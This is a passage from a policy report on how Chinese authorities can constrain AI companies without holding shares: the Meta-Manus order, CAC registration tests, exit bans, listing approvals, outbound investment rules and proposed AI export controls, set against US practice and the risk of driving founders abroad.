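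Singapore did not defend the deal. Its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said in July that China had not broken any local law by blocking it. China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports that Chee believes the home country decides whether a technology company may relocate. Founders therefore cannot rely on Singapore to protect them from Beijing.

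The same office used its power more conventionally in November, when it prohibited SoftBank from buying Swiss company ABB's robotics business in China. EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026) says this left unresolved the status of SoftBank's $5.375 billion purchase of the global business. The office clearly had jurisdiction in this case, because the business it protected was in China.

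### Other powers that do not depend on shares

Officials can intervene at several points in an AI company's life:

| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment review | NDRC office, with the commerce ministry | A foreign purchase that may affect national security | The purchase, even after completion |
| Registration of AI services | CAC | A public launch in China | The launch |
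| Party committee | The Party | Three or more Party members on the staff | Nothing formally, in a private company |
| Exit ban or travel limit | Police, courts and ministries; sometimes the employer | An investigation, a lawsuit or a security concern | A person's journey abroad |
| Approval of overseas listings | Securities regulator, and the CAC for companies with much user data | A plan to sell shares abroad | The listing |
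| Outbound investment rules | NDRC and commerce ministry | Sending money, technology or experts abroad | The investment or transfer |
| Technology export controls | Commerce and science ministries | Transferring a listed technology abroad | The transfer |

**Registration with the CAC.** The 2023 rules require providers to register public AI services. The provider tests its model and applies to the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own checks before the national office decides. Technical guidance from 2024 calls for at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, but no more than 5% of harmless ones, so a developer cannot pass by blocking every political topic.

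By the end of March 2025, the CAC had registered 346 services, including the Chinese version of Monica, an earlier assistant from Manus's founders, which was registered that month. Officials can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market by refusing to register it. But the requirement does not apply to research or to services offered only abroad, so the CAC could not have used it to stop Meta's purchase.

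**Party committees.** The Party's constitution requires an organisation with at least three full Party members to form a branch, and the Company Law requires companies to support the branch's activities. In an SOE such as China Telecom, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the committee is supposed to guide the business and ensure that it obeys the law, but the committee has no formal veto over a model or an investment.

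A Party committee's influence depends largely on who belongs to it. At ByteDance, for example, the Party secretary was also editor-in-chief. There is no well-documented example of a Party committee overruling the managers of a private AI developer. Officials benefit more clearly from the regular contact it gives them with people inside the company.

China's exit and entry law lets a ministry stop citizens from going abroad if it believes they may endanger national security or interests. Officials can also stop criminal suspects, and courts can stop people involved in unresolved lawsuits. These exit bans take effect at once and do not require a conviction.

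Travel limits can also be less formal. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely and that its parent, High-Flyer, was holding their passports. When an employer keeps the passport, there may be no government order for the employee to challenge. By July 2026 officials had extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at other private firms, according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). These limits keep researchers from taking jobs, attending conferences or meeting customers abroad.

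**Overseas listings.** Since March 2023, Chinese companies have had to file with the securities regulator and get its clearance to list abroad. A company with a foreign parent is still covered if most of its revenue, profit or assets come from China and it mainly operates there. Large platforms also need the CAC review introduced after Didi's listing in New York. These powers matter most to companies that need to raise a lot of money. The suspension of StepFun's listing shows that a listing can be halted because of a political investigation as well as the company's own conduct.

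China's new rules on outbound investment date from early June 2026, according to The Straits Times. *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026) reports that they took effect on 1 July. The rules let officials review overseas investments and transfers for national security risks. China Money Network says they also cover sending technical experts abroad and training people there. A company could therefore need approval to move a research team even if it moved no money.

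Christopher Beddor of Gavekal Dragonomics thinks the main purpose is to keep Chinese companies and investors from transferring sensitive technology without Beijing's knowledge. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, worries about how much discretion the rules give officials. James Zimmerman, chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, thought it was too early to expect companies to change their relations with Chinese partners.

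In August the NDRC proposed more detailed measures that would require investors to get approval for some foreign projects and report reinvestment abroad. Investors would also have to tell the authorities if a foreign party demanded assets or technical data in a way that threatened national security, according to METROHK's *內地修訂對外投資辦法 加強國家安全審查* (2026). The measures would give officials earlier warning of a deal like Meta's.

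### The talks on models and funding

Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the talks, that the commerce ministry met leading AI companies in June and early July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) took part, and NDRC officials attended. The proposals covered both closed and open models, including unreleased ones.

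One of these people said officials had also discussed making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal AI technology, and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. The participants had not settled the scope of the limits on models, and some thought they might apply only to future models.

Legal experts had outlined a possible system of controls at a meeting in May, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would file a simple notice before releasing basic open-source tools, and officials would review more advanced technology. The most sensitive models would stay in China or remain unpublished.

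The ministries published a milder proposal on 16 October. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's export catalogue. Companies could not export some of them at all and would need a licence to export the others. The proposed ban covers the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or important government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also cover software that uses AI to generate malicious code.

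The tests for restricting other large models include:

- training with 10²⁶ operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten in certain assessments of performance, use or efficiency.

EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft does not specify which rankings count. The choice of ranking could determine which companies the draft affects. No Chinese model was in the top ten of Artificial Analysis's index on 8 December, but one might qualify on a ranking by use or price.

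The computing threshold is high for Chinese developers. Zhipu's GLM-5 took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a model would need about fifteen times as much to reach it:

10²⁶ ÷ (6.8 × 10²⁴) ≈ 15

The parameter threshold is much easier to reach. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan Ho-him, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models that exceed it.

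A company could still serve foreign users with a restricted model. The commerce ministry told Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) that controls apply when restricted technology leaves China. Installing such a model on a foreign customer's computers would count as an export, but using it to answer the customer's questions over the internet would not. A company running the model in its own cloud abroad, or a developer releasing a model openly, could get a licence almost automatically. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

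Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura described this to Reuters as a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad. The compromise protects the developers' foreign revenue but may still affect training. Researchers at major laboratories were asking whether the controls cover work on foreign-owned servers overseas.

One part, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. The notice from 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry, requires companies to register before they sell or license any of the proposed technologies abroad. They must also register if a foreign party is about to own or control technology in China, which would cover many deals like Meta's. The requirement includes transfers already under way. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process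 for open releases and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

Public consultation on the catalogue closed on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. The ministries do not appear to have announced a rule on who may fund AI start-ups either. In April there were reports, which Reuters could not verify, that technology companies would need approval before accepting American capital. Even without such a rule, officials can use the foreign investment review against individual deals.

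### How these powers compare with a 1% stake

A golden share can work earlier than any of these powers. The state's director at ByteDance's subsidiary can object to a new editor-in-chief before the appointment, whereas the NDRC acted against Meta only after the purchase. The investigation took 109 days from the commerce ministry's statement to the order, and Manus announced its return to independence 106 days later. But negotiating a golden share takes time, as it did at Tencent. An exit ban or an order to remove an app is much faster in an emergency.

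Officials can also use foreign investment rules, travel limits and export controls to influence who buys a company, where its researchers live and whether it transfers a model abroad, even if the company never sold the state a share. ByteDance's state director is not known to control any of these decisions. Administrative powers are less useful for everyday decisions, because the NDRC can prohibit a sale but has no board seat from which to follow a company's budget or suggest a different strategy.

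The main advantage of a golden share over a formal order is that the state can use it quietly. A director's objection in a board meeting stays private, whereas the Manus order made headlines worldwide and warned foreign investors about Chinese AI companies. Some administrative pressure, such as a request to hand in a passport, is just as quiet.

State powers that require no shares constrain an AI developer more than state shareholdings do. A founder can refuse a state investor or give it no voting rights, as Liang did with most of DeepSeek's state investors, but cannot opt out of export controls or border checks.

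### Security, and the risk of driving founders away

Beijing argues that AI can harm national security and that a country should control where its most sensitive technology goes. The commerce ministry warned that others could use exported technology to attack infrastructure and government systems. It told Xinhua that the October proposal was routine and not aimed at any country (*China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies*, 2026). But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the proposal to competition with Washington and to Chinese worries about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in software.

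The United States uses similar powers. It restricts chip exports, limits American investment in Chinese AI and screens foreign acquisitions. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone until Washington eased the controls. In October the Treasury proposed new limits on investment in China. METROHK's *商務部堅決反對美國對外投資限制新規* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called them discriminatory.

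CFIUS has also undone completed deals. It made the Chinese company Kunlun sell the dating app Grindr, which Kunlun had bought in stages from 2016, because of concerns about American users' data. So Beijing was not unusual in reversing a purchase after it closed. But Grindr was an American business when Kunlun bought it, whereas Manus had already left China when Meta bought it. American law also gives companies more protection. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond. China published no reasons for its order against Meta and gave no right of appeal.

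The security argument is also weaker for Manus, an agent that relies on other companies' models, than for an unreleased model that can break into computer systems. Meta had owned Manus for four months by the time of the order, so it could already have learned much of what the team knew. The order makes more sense as a way to keep the founders working for a Chinese-led company and to discourage others from selling. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told AP that China had shown it would "play hardball" over AI talent, and expected the order to deter similar acquisitions.

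Critics think it will also encourage founders to leave China earlier. Chinese technology workers told the Washington Post that the case had revealed "a new red line". A founder who expects to need American investors or an American buyer now has a reason to start abroad, before there is valuable technology in China for officials to protect. TechNews' *中國加強監管海外投資，限制 AI 高科技人才外流* (2026) relays a report by Radio France Internationale that the new limits on investment and talent worried businesses.

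Manus's recovery is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument. It raised more money after the order than before and is expanding in Beijing, so losing a foreign buyer did not ruin it. But its founders were under exit bans when they lost the deal, so their later decisions are weak evidence of what founders who were free to leave would choose. The loss would come from companies that never start in China, which would not appear in Chinese investment figures.

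Leaving early is not easy either. Many founders need Chinese engineers, and the outbound rules may keep an established team from following them. Founders may also have relatives in China or want to visit. Students and researchers who are already abroad and have not yet started a company can probably avoid these limits most easily. If more of them stay there, keeping control of existing start-ups will have lost Beijing some future ones.
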